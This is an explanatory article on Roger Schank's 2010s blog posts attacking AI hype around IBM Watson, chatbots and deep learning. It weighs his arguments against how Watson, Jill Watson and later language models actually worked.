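# Roger Schank's blog posts against AI hype in the 2010s

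## Schank's research and his posts on AI

Roger Schank (1946–2023) was an American computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who wrote some of the first programs meant to understand stories. From the late 1960s he tried to get computers to understand ordinary English sentences by studying how people understand them. In the 2010s, while running a company that built online courses, he published a series of angry blog posts and short essays about the AI of the time. He wrote that IBM, the press and most of the industry were passing off keyword matching as thought. By keyword matching he meant choosing a response by finding words in the input that also occur in stored text, with no model of what the words mean.

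Schank wrote about AI as an insider. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*, he was a professor at Stanford from 1968 to 1973 and at Yale from 1974 to 1989. He then moved to Northwestern to set up the Institute for the Learning Sciences with a ten-year, $30 million grant from Andersen Consulting. He cofounded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 and founded the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. At Yale he also chaired the computer science department and directed the university's AI project from 1981, as a former colleague recalled in *Artificial Intelligence Just Lost a Leader* (2023). Lohr's *In memoriam*, an obituary written for the New York Times, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said Schank was "required reading" when Pinker was a graduate student in the late 1970s.

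### Programs that read stories

Schank started from the premise that people use words to get at ideas and then keep the ideas. Conceptual dependency, his scheme from the late 1960s, represents the meaning of a sentence independently of its words. For example, it represents "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary got a book from John" as the same act of transfer, with John as the giver, Mary as the receiver and the book as the thing transferred. A program that only compares words would find some shared nouns but different subjects and verbs. A program that holds the conceptual dependency structure can work out from either sentence who has the book now.

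In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, granted that Schank's procedures might yield a structure for "will you come to dinner with me this evening?" But he found it hard to see how they could ever capture a shy young man's longing for love in those words. Schank quoted the passage in *Should we fear AI or just fear the people who write about AI?* (2016) and said he had always liked the question.

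A program that can understand single sentences may still fail to understand a story, because stories leave most things out. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson addressed this problem in their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding*. A script is a stored outline of a familiar sequence of events, such as eating in a restaurant, which a program can use to infer what a story leaves unsaid. In the classic example, which Schank retold in *The SPGU Tool* (2017), John went into a restaurant, ordered lobster, paid the check and left. SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), his students' program from the mid-1970s, could then answer the question "What did John eat?"

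The story doesn't mention eating, but SAM could infer it from a restaurant script, which lists in order what normally happens: the customer comes in, sits down, orders, gets the food from a waitress, eats it, pays and leaves. SAM matched the stated events to steps in the script and assumed that the steps between them had also happened. Since customers eat what they order and John ordered lobster, SAM inferred that he ate lobster. The script also includes a waitress, so SAM could answer "Who did he pay?", and it links the payment to the meal, so SAM could answer "Why did he pay her?"

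Schank (1991) admitted in *Where's the AI?* that SAM was slow and could read only a few stories in a few subject areas. Its 1978 successor, FRUMP, was much faster because it extracted only the gist. It covered about fifty subject areas and succeeded on roughly 75% of the stories within them. FRUMP was most likely the unnamed Yale program that Schank described in *Learning about AI by watching Family Feud* (2016). That program read stories from the UPI news wire, summarised them and answered questions about them. The lab first had to write out the background for each kind of story, such as what happens on a diplomatic visit, why people go and what the two sides hope to gain.

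Schank's team showed the program to visitors from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency funding it. The visitors were impressed, but Schank became upset. The program read a story about an earthquake in Iran exactly as it had many times while the team prepared. A person would have complained about hearing the same story twice, or asked whether this was a new earthquake, but the program had learned nothing from reading. Schank traced his shift from studying language to studying learning to that day.

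Case-based reasoning, which Schank claimed to have invented in the 1980s, belongs to this second period. It means solving a new problem by recalling a similar past case and adapting it. His example was CHEF, a program by one of his doctoral students that worked out new recipes from old ones, using whatever ingredients the cook had in the house. Asked for beef with broccoli, such a program can start from a stored recipe for beef with green beans, swap the vegetable and adjust the steps that no longer fit. If it then stores the result, it has one more case to use later, a kind of change that the earthquake story had not produced.

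All of these programs depended on knowledge representation, the encoding of facts about the world in a form a program can reason with. In Schank's lab, people did this encoding by hand. When a Defense Department sponsor wanted to put FRUMP to real use, the lab spent a year hiring people to write in more knowledge, and the program became only slightly more reliable. A commercial descendant called ATRANS, which only read money-transfer messages between banks, took about thirty man-years, on top of the work on SAM and FRUMP. Schank reported these figures in *Where's the AI?* and concluded that most of the labour in AI does not look like AI.

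### Expert systems and the first AI winter

Expert systems drew the investors to AI in those years. These programs applied hand-written rules taken from human experts. A "knowledge engineer" would interview a geologist, say, and write down rules of the form "if these minerals occur together, suspect that ore". Software called the inference engine then checked which conclusions followed from the facts of a new case. Venture capitalists wanted a product they could sell many times, so companies sold the engine and its programming tools as an empty "shell", and customers supplied their own rules.

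Schank thought this discarded the only hard part, working out what experts know and how they use it. His second objection was that experts get faster as they learn more, whereas every added rule made an expert system slower. He put this most neatly in *AI?*, an essay for the website Edge.org (Schank, 2008).

An AI winter is a period in which disappointment with AI reduces funding and research. Schank warned of one early. In 1991 he recalled running a panel on the subject at the 1982 National Conference on Artificial Intelligence, but the published discussion he cited is from the 1984 conference. In *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015), he wrote that the winter began in 1984, was caused by the overselling of expert systems, and ended the language research he cared about. Much of the anger in his posts comes from that experience.

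Schank wrote in the 2008 essay that in the 1970s and 1980s he used to tell reporters that machines as smart as people would arrive within his lifetime. He called this a safe answer, since nobody could prove him wrong, and said he no longer believed it. He now expected specialised systems, such as one with information on every shipping accident that had ever happened and why it happened.

### The posts

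Schank most often criticized IBM Watson, the question-answering system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM later gave the Watson name to many products, which it marketed as "cognitive computing" and said could understand, reason and learn. He also regularly criticized deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

Schank's earliest known pieces of the decade are two more answers to Edge.org's annual question to scientists and writers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Schank, 2014) proposed retiring his own field's name, and *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (Schank, 2015) mocked the fear of robots. His tone was still fairly mild in September 2015, when Singularity Weblog's *The Call for a Storytelling Computer* reported his view that Google Search was useful but not intelligent, and that Watson was much the same. Four weeks later, when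 IBM was airing an advertisement in which Watson chatted with Bob Dylan, Schank called Watson "a big lie".

From then on Schank published pieces in quick succession, mostly on Education Outrage, a blog he otherwise used to attack algebra lessons and standardised tests. Titles such as *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI* (2016) and *Could IBM stop lying about Watson already?* (2016) show their tone. The last new piece, FinTech Futures' *Ten questions for, and about, AI*, appeared in the trade magazine *Banking Technology*. All table entries without a named venue come from the blog.

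| Date | Piece | Target | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Artificial Intelligence* (Edge.org) | The name "AI" and the dream of humanlike machines | Nobody ever really tried to build such machines, and nobody needs to; computers should do "bits and pieces" of what people do |
| 2015 | *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (Edge.org) | Media fear of AI; Watson on *Jeopardy!* | A machine that counts fast has no idea what it is counting, and is nothing to be afraid of |
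| 19 Oct 2015 | *Bob Dylan, IBM, Watson and the lies surrounding massive text processing* | IBM's Dylan advertisement | Finding statistical patterns in a text is different from understanding it |
| 19 Nov 2015 | *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* | IBM's "cognitive computing" campaign | Reasoning takes goals, plans and past experience, which Watson lacks; a new AI winter is coming |
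| 30 Nov 2015 | *Key word analysis is not AI* | Humai, a start-up promising to move dead people's consciousness into artificial bodies | Working out a proverb takes thinking about goals, which keyword matching leaves out |
| 17 Jan 2016 | *IBM is at it again* | A commercial in which Watson advises a schoolteacher | Watson could not hold the conversation that IBM scripted for it |
| 21 Apr 2016 | *Thank You Indiana* | Indiana's school standards on computing and AI | Siri, chatbots and Watson give a voice to things that people wrote |
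| 28 Apr 2016 | *Could IBM stop lying about Watson already?* | Claims that Watson could replace data scientists; IBM's venture with Sesame Street | Watson would not understand what its users were asking |
| 3 May 2016 | *AI is nowhere near working* | Deep learning; face and speech recognition at Facebook, Apple and Google | Software that matches a face cannot tell that the man looks frightening, as any dog can |
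| 9 May 2016 | *Boredom spurs creativity* | Deep learning and Watson; people glued to their phones | Boredom requires goals, creativity requires boredom, and these machines have neither |
| 15 May 2016 | *Should we fear AI or just fear the people who write about AI?* | Press reports on a chatbot teaching assistant at Georgia Tech | The program did no more than ELIZA did in the 1960s |
| 31 May 2016 | *Is IBM trying to kill off AI research* | IBM's use of the word "cognitive" | Claiming that the problems are solved will scare researchers away from them |
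| 25 Oct 2016 | *Learning about AI by watching Family Feud* | The physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings; loose business talk of "AI" | People answer questions by imagining scenes; a program that no experience changes is not AI |
| 7 Mar 2017 | *The SPGU Tool* | Chatbots and stories of an AI takeover | The script technology of the 1970s can still give expert help within a well-defined task |
| 13 Mar 2017 | *Stop the AI BS already* | Eleven news outlets, by name | Counting a word such as "faith" does not reveal what it means |
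| Sept 2017 | *Ten questions for, and about, AI* (*Banking Technology*) | Venture capitalists, large companies and the media | Any person can easily answer ten everyday questions that no computer answers well |

Schank mentions IBM or Watson in all eleven of the blog posts from before March 2017, including the ones about Indiana and Family Feud, but in neither of the two from that month. Nearly every post starts from something that had just annoyed him, usually an advertisement or a headline. He then asks what a person would have to know to do the thing described, and says that the machine knows none of it. He is sometimes funny. When Indiana demanded that eighth-graders distinguish humans from machines, he joked that he had used a machine to make toast that morning and that he could not type on people. Even in the angriest post, he followed "Watson is a fraud" immediately by conceding that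 it could crunch words and that some people might find value in that.

Schank was also selling a product, which he announced in a post on 7 March 2017. It was a planning assistant named after the initials of the 1977 book. It follows a user through the steps of a known task, such as setting up a clinical trial, and shows a short video of an expert's story when the user seems to be heading for trouble. His example was the "Happy Dog Story". A drug company found a compound that made dogs very happy and moved quickly to human trials. Some months later the dogs had all killed each other, and the people running the trials did not know. The program is meant to show this story when a planner relies on early data that someone should keep checking. It combines a script with a stored case, much as the Yale programs did, although people have to write the scripts and collect the stories. Schank did not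 claim that such systems were very intelligent. He had written in 2015 that a similar story-finding program "doesn't know what it is saying".

The post of 19 November 2015 circulated the longest. The trade publication FinTech Futures ran a lightly edited version as *Cognitive computing is not cognitive at all*. In February 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported that IBM was retreating from Watson, Schank republished the post with a note pointing to the article, and another blogger excerpted it in *IBM and AI. An Abandonment of Watson?* (2021). No later text of his on AI has been found, nor any from 2010 to 2013. But the blog posts probably began before the first one in the table, since it refers to an earlier column on why neither people nor computers learn by reading.

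The posts are about the AI of roughly 2011 to 2017. OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text), in 2020, and ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months before Schank died on 29 January 2023. He is not known to have commented on either. Lohr's obituary connects him with ChatGPT, but it relies on computer scientists such as Kristian Hammond, a former student of Schank's, who thought language models might at last make his teacher's ideas workable.

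## Word matching and understanding: the case against Watson, Siri and chatbots

Most of Schank's posts make the same argument about a new product. He wrote in *Stop the AI BS already* that the AI of the day is "all about counting words and finding superficial patterns among them". He argued that what people mean depends on background knowledge, goals and context that their words leave out, and concluded that the systems do not understand.

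Schank's argument also depends on his assumption that a program can't learn the missing knowledge from words alone. This is easy to accept for a program with a single text, but much less obvious for one with millions, since other writers often spell out what one leaves out.

### Dylan, the pig and "what is Zion?"

In IBM's 2015 advertisement, Watson told Bob Dylan that it could read 800 million pages a second and that his key themes included "time passes" and "love fades". Schank replied in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* that anyone who remembered the 1960s would call Dylan a protest singer. "The Times They Are a-Changin'" does not mention Vietnam or civil rights, and Dylan probably never sang the word "anti-war", so counting his words would not show what he was singing about.

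This is a good case against analysing the lyrics alone. But to show what the song was about, Schank quoted a web page that ranked it first among Dylan's protest songs and connected it with the civil rights movement. A program that only counted the words near Dylan's name on such pages would soon find "protest". "Love fades" is also less silly than Schank made it sound, since Dylan wrote about failed love for decades. IBM also scripted the conversation, so it is poor evidence of what Watson could or couldn't do.

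In the same post, Schank gave the example of someone saying they are worried because a friend has been buying a lot of sleeping pills. A person hearing this thinks of suicide and suggests hurrying over to talk to the friend. Schank wrote that Watson would do neither. But "suicide" often occurs near "sleeping pills" in text, so word statistics could well be enough to infer the risk of suicide. Suggesting the visit is harder, because it requires working out what someone should do now.

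His fullest example is the proverb "a pig with two masters will soon starve", in *Key word analysis is not AI*. Schank used to ask about proverbs in job interviews, and found that many adults could not explain them. He thought that anyone could work this one out by reasoning roughly as follows:

1. We were talking about my life, and now this man is talking about pigs. He must be making an analogy.
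2. Why would the pig starve? Somebody has to feed it, and either master might.
3. Each master may think that the other is doing the feeding.
4. I have two bosses. He is telling me that neither may think they need to look out for me.

Very little of this is in the words. The listener has to know how farm animals get their food, what people tend to assume about each other, and what his own situation at work is. Schank added that giving a program the meaning of every proverb would not help, because it still could not relate the advice to anyone's goals. He was sure Watson would fail but had not tried it, and he challenged IBM to test it on "a stitch in time saves nine" and tell him the result.

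He made a similar argument about speech in *AI is nowhere near working*. When a friend told him that speech recognition had made real progress, Schank answered in Hungarian. The friend could not repeat any of it, because people who don't know a language can't hear where its words begin and end. Schank concluded that people recognise speech by using what they know about the speaker and the topic to guess what the speaker is likely to say. He thought Siri could not do this.

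The Hungarian sentence shows only that a listener has to know the language, and engineers dealt with this by training their systems on recordings of it. Those systems also guessed at ambiguous sounds by favouring word sequences that were common in text. The friend was right that they had become much more accurate.

Schank gave a better example in the same post. A man he played softball with asked him, "what is Zion?" Schank heard the words clearly but had no idea what the man wanted to find out until several sentences later. Turning speech into text is a different task from working out why someone is asking, and Siri in 2016 was far better at the first.

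### How Watson chose an answer

In IBM's next commercial, Watson told a schoolteacher it had read that teaching was the hardest job in the world. In *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI*, Schank asked how Watson had selected that remark from everything it had read containing the word "teacher". A copywriter selected it for the commercial, but IBM's researchers had published a detailed account of how Watson selected its answers on *Jeopardy!*, a process that involved much more than keyword matching.

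*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), published shortly before the televised match, describes the system, called DeepQA. Watson first parsed the clue and looked for a word naming the kind of answer required, such as "maneuver" in a chess clue whose answer is castling. It then searched its stored texts and databases and collected several hundred candidate answers, which a quick filter reduced to about a hundred. For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again with the candidate added to the query, and more than fifty scoring programs rated the evidence.

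Some of these scorers did count words. An example is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and the stored sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counted shared words, giving rare words more weight, rated Ford and Nixon almost equally because both names are in the sentence. Another scorer compared the grammatical structure of the clue and the sentence, which showed that the answer was Nixon, the person pardoned.

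Other scorers used dates and geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and chose Cervantes. Another clue was about the country that shares Chile's longest land border. Simple search favoured Bolivia because a border dispute had often been in the news, but geographical evidence helped Watson choose Argentina.

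Watson then had to combine the scores. According to Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, it added up a candidate's scores x₁, x₂, … with a weight β for each, and converted the total into an estimated probability that the candidate was right:

E = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

IBM set the weights by training on 25,000 old clues with known answers, so a scorer whose high ratings usually went to correct answers got more weight. Watson pressed the buzzer if its best candidate's confidence was above a threshold that depended on the state of the game.

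The extra machinery made Watson much more accurate than IBM's previous question-answering system. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, the older system got only 47% right when it answered just the 5% of clues it was most confident about. By 2010 Watson could answer the 70% it was most confident about and get about 85% of them right.

So Schank's first premise was false of the Watson system that won the quiz show. He was also wrong to write in *Is IBM trying to kill off AI research* that knowledge representation "does not exist at all in Watson". Watson could translate part of a clue about Florida's northern border into the relation borders(Florida, ?x, north), and it used databases of facts and word meanings. But he was right that Watson relied mainly on text. Ferrucci and colleagues report that Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues. IBM later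 sold quite different products under the Watson name, so these papers can't show how all of them worked.

Schank was wrong when he wrote in his 2015 Edge.org essay that "Watson depends on Google". Watson had no access to the web during play. Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues explain in *Textual resource acquisition and engineering* that they started with a copy of Wikipedia from August 2010 and added sources such as dictionaries, the Bible and Shakespeare. They also used Yahoo!, not Google, to find up to 100 web pages on each of several hundred thousand popular topics, and stored the most relevant passages. The collection grew from 13 to 59 gigabytes, and accuracy rose from 59% to about 70%.

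Schank would have been right to say that Watson depended on search. Its scorers could choose the right answer only if its searches had produced it as a candidate. The searches did so for 87% of questions in IBM's tests, according to *Finding needles in the haystack*. But finding a page that contains the answer is only part of the job. Lieberman (2011), in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, suggested that viewers type the clues into Google for comparison, and warned that picking the answer out of the resulting pages is "no mean feat".

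Schank's evidence in the Edge.org essay was a clue about the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal on the parallel bars in 1904. In his account, a human contestant said that Eyser was missing an arm, and Watson then said "What is a leg?" and lost for leaving out "missing". This is nearly right, but the contestant, Ken Jennings, said that Eyser had only one hand. The host at first accepted Watson's answer, because a human who said "leg" after Jennings would have been correcting him. But Watson could not hear the other players, so the show changed the ruling.

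Schank argued that Watson failed because it did not know what an oddity is. David Ferrucci, who led the project, also blamed the word "oddity". Lieberman pointed out that recognising something as odd requires knowing what is normal. Watson could not tell whether someone had written a sentence because it was true or because it was surprising. This is good evidence for Schank's second premise.

However, Schank also claimed that people "would have done fine" if the question had been what was weird about Eyser. The clue was almost exactly that question, and neither human champion got it right. Jennings understood what kind of answer it needed but did not know the fact, while Watson at least identified the right limb.

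### ELIZA and Jill Watson

In May 2016 the press reported that one of the teaching assistants in an AI course at Georgia Tech was a program called Jill Watson. Its creator, Ashok Goel, had not told the students. Schank assumed that Goel was "just playing around" and blamed the journalists. He wrote in *Should we fear AI or just fear the people who write about AI?* that the program did no more than ELIZA, and possibly less.

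ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words into questions. It had a list of keywords, each with patterns to look for and templates for replies. In a conversation that Schank reprinted, the user complains of spending too much time with computers. The program finds the keyword and prints a stock reply, "Why do you mention computers?" When the user types "You are one", it copies whatever follows "you are" into a template and prints, "Does it please you to believe I am one?" Later the user types "I suppose I am" and gets the reply "How long have you been ?" The template has a slot for the words after "I am", but the user typed nothing after them.

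Jill Watson had a different job, which was to answer questions in a course's online forum. Goel says in *The Return of Jill Watson* that the first version used IBM's Watson platform and based its answers on class syllabi. The team also gave it 40,000 questions and answers from earlier semesters, according to DOGObooks' *Georgia Tech's Teaching Assistant Jill Watson Turns Out To Be A Robot*. Lalith Polepeddi, a graduate student who helped build it, recalled that it often got stuck on keywords at first. When a student asked about organising a meet-up to go over the video lessons, it recommended a textbook to supplement them. By the end of the semester it could answer many routine questions, and Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant* (2016) gave a goal of 40 percent.

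Schank described such programs as finding and printing "responses previously written by people". That seems a fair description of the first Jill Watson, and the meet-up mistake is what he would have expected. But the comparison with ELIZA is unfair, because Jill Watson had to find the right answer among thousands, and students could use that answer, whereas ELIZA had no information to give. Schank partly granted this but thought it uninteresting, because answering questions about due dates is "basically robotic in the first place".

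*Jill Watson* (2024), from Georgia Tech's Design Intelligence Lab, describes how later versions combine ChatGPT with a search of the course materials. A classifier rejects questions unrelated to the course. The system then retrieves relevant passages from instructor-approved materials, and ChatGPT uses them to write an answer. The system also stores the student's earlier exchanges so that a conversation can continue. Schank's description no longer fits the program because it now composes its own sentences.

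AI-ALOE, a research institute that helped develop Jill Watson, reports that courses using it had higher completion rates, more A grades and fewer Cs. Goel says only that its use "correlates" with better grades, so other differences between the courses may explain part of the improvement.

### From word counts to language models

Schank lumped deep learning together with keyword search, and once called it "'deep learning' whatever that is". By then researchers had been using it for language for several years. In 2013, a team at Google released word2vec, which trains a small neural network to predict which words occur near each other. The network learns a list of a few hundred numbers for each word, and words used in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. A keyword program treats "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated unless someone lists them as synonyms. Word2vec gives them similar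 numbers, so a program that uses these numbers can apply much of what it learns about one word to the other.

Schank could have replied that this was still a kind of counting, and he would have had a point about word2vec. In *Stop the AI BS already* he discussed the different meanings of "faith": having faith in a company means believing its products are good, while being faithful in a marriage means not having affairs. Word2vec gives each word a single list of numbers, which mixes its different senses together.

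Language models work differently. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that could come next:

P(next word | all the words so far)

Training repeatedly adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. A table that counts word sequences can't predict the next word well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten words, so almost any new passage contains sequences that nobody has written before, and the table's count for them is zero. The network has to generalise from the sequences in its training data. It also computes new numbers for each word from the words around it, so "faith" gets different numbers in a sentence about a company than in one about a religion.

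Background knowledge helps a model predict text. Suppose a model reads SAM's story about John and the lobster and must continue the sentence "John ate". To predict "lobster" reliably in stories like this, it helps to know what happens in restaurants, and nobody gives the model a script. A model might also choose "lobster" only because the story mentions no other food. To test for this, one can add that the kitchen had run out of lobster and that John had soup instead. Today's models learned mostly by predicting text, and they handle such changes easily, which is strong evidence against the step that Schank took for granted.

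They can also explain the pig with two masters, which Schank considered "way out of bounds for what AI can do today" in 2015, though he added "Tomorrow maybe." However, a familiar proverb is now a rather weak test of reasoning. The web is full of explanations of proverbs, including Schank's own explanation of this one, and a model may have learned the answer from them. A newly invented saying would be a better test, especially in a conversation about something else, where the model would have to recognize without prompting that the speaker was making an analogy.

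### Would a machine that passed understand?

Schank would not have accepted success on such tests as proof of understanding. He rejected strong AI, the philosopher John Searle's name for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally thinks and understands. Searle attacked this view in 1980 with the Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. People outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand any of the messages. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, and his main example was the story-reading programs from Schank's lab.

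Schank recalled in *Is IBM trying to kill off AI research* that Searle had visited the lab for a week, talked more to the students than to him, and then written "a somewhat nasty article". Schank took the article as an attack on himself and insisted that he had never held the strong AI position. He used to tell his classes that he was a "fleshist", meaning that he would believe a person who said something was thinking, but not a machine that said the same thing.

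His examples therefore prove less than he wanted. Schank would have denied that Watson was thinking even if it had explained the pig proverb perfectly, so its inability to do so can't be the reason for denying it. The examples are still good evidence about what Watson could do, which is what mattered to anyone deciding whether to believe IBM's advertisements.

Alan Turing's classic 1950 reply to views like fleshism was that we can't observe other people's thoughts, so we judge that they think from what they say and do. Anyone who refuses to judge machines the same way should explain what flesh has that machines lack and why it matters, but Schank doesn't do this in his post.

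A fleshist could answer that we know more about other people than their words. They have brains like ours, and each of us knows from experience that such a brain can think. Language models learn from so much human writing that they might sound thoughtful whether or not they understood anything. These are good reasons to want more evidence from a machine than from a person, but they don't justify Schank's rule, which would dismiss anything a machine said, however well it did. He may not have held to the rule very firmly. Three weeks before the fleshist post, he asked whether a computer could have creative thoughts and answered, "Of course it could in principle".

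## Learning, goals and fear: what Schank required of a real AI

Schank did not think anything a machine said could prove that it was thinking, but he did set requirements for calling a program AI. It would have to learn from whatever happened to it, have goals, and imagine situations. In 2017 he turned these requirements into ten questions, which are easier to check than his general statements.

### Learning from every experience

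In his *Family Feud* post of October 2016, Schank wrote that a program "isn't 'an AI' at all" if it does not change as a result of every interaction. He had held this view since his lab's program at Yale read the same report of an earthquake in Iran yet again without detecting the repetition. As an example of such learning, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Through Storytelling* (2015) describes a household robot that overcooks the meat and does better next time.

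Taken literally, the rule is too easy to satisfy, since a counter on a website changes with every visit. The reactions Schank wanted from the Yale program make his meaning clearer. He wanted it to complain that it had heard the story before, which would have required only a record of what it had read. He wanted it to ask whether this was a new earthquake, which would have required comparing dates and places. He also wanted it to remark that Iran had been having a lot of earthquakes lately, which would have required noticing a pattern unprompted.

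The rule is also too strict as a definition of intelligence. After a brain operation in 1953, an American named Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He would read the same magazine over and over as if it were new, much like the program at Yale. Yet he could hold a conversation, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. Learning from every experience is very useful, but Molaison was intelligent even though he had lost most of that ability.

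The AI assistants of 2025 and 2026 meet Schank's requirement only in part. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. Within one conversation, the model can still point out that a user has pasted in the same earthquake report twice, because the whole conversation is part of its input. In a new conversation, it has no record of the report.

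Developers have dealt with this mainly by storing information outside the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to draw on a user's earlier chats. Such software finds relevant pieces of past conversations and adds them to the model's input, which partly resembles Schank's case-based reasoning. But it helps only when the software finds the right piece, and it doesn't change the model's underlying skills.

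Changing the weights after each experience is harder. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested a method called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and trains on its own notes. The model then answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it took in more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, whereas people don't usually forget one news story because they read another.

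### Boredom and imagination

In *Boredom spurs creativity*, Schank complained that neither phone owners nor "deep learning" computers are ever bored. His example of a phone owner was a friend's teenage son, who rang his doorbell in the spring of 2016 and was already looking at his phone when Schank opened the door. Schank argued that you get bored when something stops you from doing what you want to do or solving a problem you want to solve, and that your mind then wanders and has new ideas. He concluded that Watson can't be creative because it wants nothing and so can't be bored.

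Schank's claim that boredom requires goals is plausible, but his claim that creativity requires boredom is much less plausible. He supported the second claim with Wittgenstein's remark that creative thinking happens in bed, in the bath and on the bus, but he said those places helped because nobody was there to distract Wittgenstein. Schank also described how a computer might be creative by trying to explain something, considering hypotheses, imagining alternatives and then inventing its own explanation. A program could do all of this without being bored.

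Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works in a somewhat similar way. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. This is evidence that a machine can have an original idea without picking the problem itself, though not that it is curious, since people chose the problem and the scoring.

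Schank took his evidence about imagination from *Family Feud*, a television quiz in which two families guess the most popular answers to survey questions. When the host asked for something people might hide in a freezer, the first contestant said "a dead body". Schank thought the contestant had pictured a freezer and connected it with something seen before. He could do the same, picturing a freezer in a garage from a film whose title he had forgotten.

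Another contestant answered marijuana. Schank suggested that this person had turned a general question into a personal one, "what do I have that I often hide?" A third question was what Mr. Peanut's wife might do to him for cheating on her, given the things people do to nuts. The top answer was "crack him". To find it, a contestant has to infer that she is angry and think of a word that applies both to nuts and to hitting someone over the head.

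Schank's guesses about how the contestants got their answers are perceptive, though he had no way of checking them. He concluded that neither text search nor statistics could produce such answers, because people have no texts in their minds. This doesn't follow, since a program can reach the same answer in a different way. People who have seen films with bodies in freezers also write about them, and a language model can learn the connection from what they write.

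Schank also wrote that no one in AI was working on how to imagine events and work out what would happen next, which was wrong even in 2016. Seven months before he wrote this, DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly by exploring thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move. But Go has fixed rules, and no program of the time could have worked out in the same way what an angry wife would do next.

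Schank himself didn't understand one answer. Asked what women at a nursing home might do if a male stripper performed there, a contestant said "make it rain", and Schank's wife had to explain that it means throwing money at the performer. Schank took this as a reminder that intelligent people keep learning new things. A language model has the same difficulty with slang that appeared after its training, unless it can look the expression up or the user explains it.

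### The ten-question test

Schank introduced the ten questions in FinTech Futures in September 2017 by saying that any person could easily answer them and no computer could answer them well. He didn't rule out a computer doing so one day.

The question about pizza is the easiest to analyse. You invite a friend to dinner, and he replies that he ordered a pizza a moment ago. Schank asks what the friend will eat, whether he will use cutlery, and why he will stick to his plans. The friend has said nothing about eating or cutlery, so the answers depend on inferences like these:

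1. I offered him dinner and he replied by mentioning a pizza, so the pizza must have something to do with whether he is coming.
2. People order food because they intend to eat it, and he has only just ordered, so he hasn't eaten yet.
3. People normally eat one dinner in an evening. He will eat the pizza, and he is turning down my invitation.
4. Most people eat pizza with their hands, so he probably won't use a knife and fork.
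5. If he came to my house, the pizza would go to waste. People dislike that, so he will keep to his plan.

Schank himself mentioned the intention to eat, the use of hands and the dislike of waste. He added that a machine might know that Donald Trump eats pizza with a knife and fork. The first answer is much like SAM's inference in the 1970s that John ate the lobster he ordered. The last is harder because it depends on what the friend wants as well as what usually happens.

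The other nine questions require quite different things:

| Question | What a good answer needs | Could a human stranger answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can Watson help me make smarter decisions, as its advertisement says? | Everyday knowledge of computers and decisions | Yes; Schank's own answer was that it could help but could not decide |
| Does what I am writing make sense? | Everyday knowledge, and opinions to compare the text with | Yes |
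| I am thinking of driving from Florida to New York. What do you think? | Knowledge of the asker, such as the state of their car | Only after asking some questions |
| What advice did I give a friend's son who wants to leave school and learn car repair? | Knowledge of Schank's opinions | Only by guessing |
| Is there anything else I need to know? | Knowledge of what the asker is doing and has already heard | Only during a conversation |
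| How can I grow my business? | Knowledge of the business, and experience of similar cases | Only in general terms |
| What would you first ask Bob Dylan? | Curiosity of one's own | Yes |
| Whom do you love more: your parents, your spouse or your dog? | Feelings of one's own | Yes |
| What would you ask Stephen King if you wanted to write a novel? | Wants of one's own, and ideally some experience of writing | Yes |

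Not everyone could easily answer all ten questions. Schank admitted that the one about the drive is hard if you don't know the asker. He also said that people who knew him could guess what he told the boy, because they would know he thought children should follow their own interests. A language model trained on his blog could make the same guess, so the question about the boy tests familiarity with Schank more than intelligence. Schank gave no rules for marking the answers, so two judges could easily disagree about whether a program had passed.

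The business author Chunka Mui repeated the test approvingly in Insurance Thought Leadership's *10 Questions That Reveal AI's Limits*. Mui expected most AI tools to offer routes, travel times and restaurants for a drive to New York, but not to consider whether the driver was up to the journey or would enjoy it. According to Mui, many researchers had explored the abilities that Schank described, but none had mastered them.

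AI has improved most clearly in everyday knowledge. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing this knowledge with pairs of sentences, asking what a word such as "it" refers to in each. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large," "it" is the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer to the suitcase, and the grammar gives no clue. By the early 2020s language models got more than 90% of such questions right. The assistants of 2025 and 2026 routinely make the kind of inference the pizza question requires. In 2025 they still sometimes got trick versions of familiar puzzles wrong, but that is a much smaller problem than the one Schank described.

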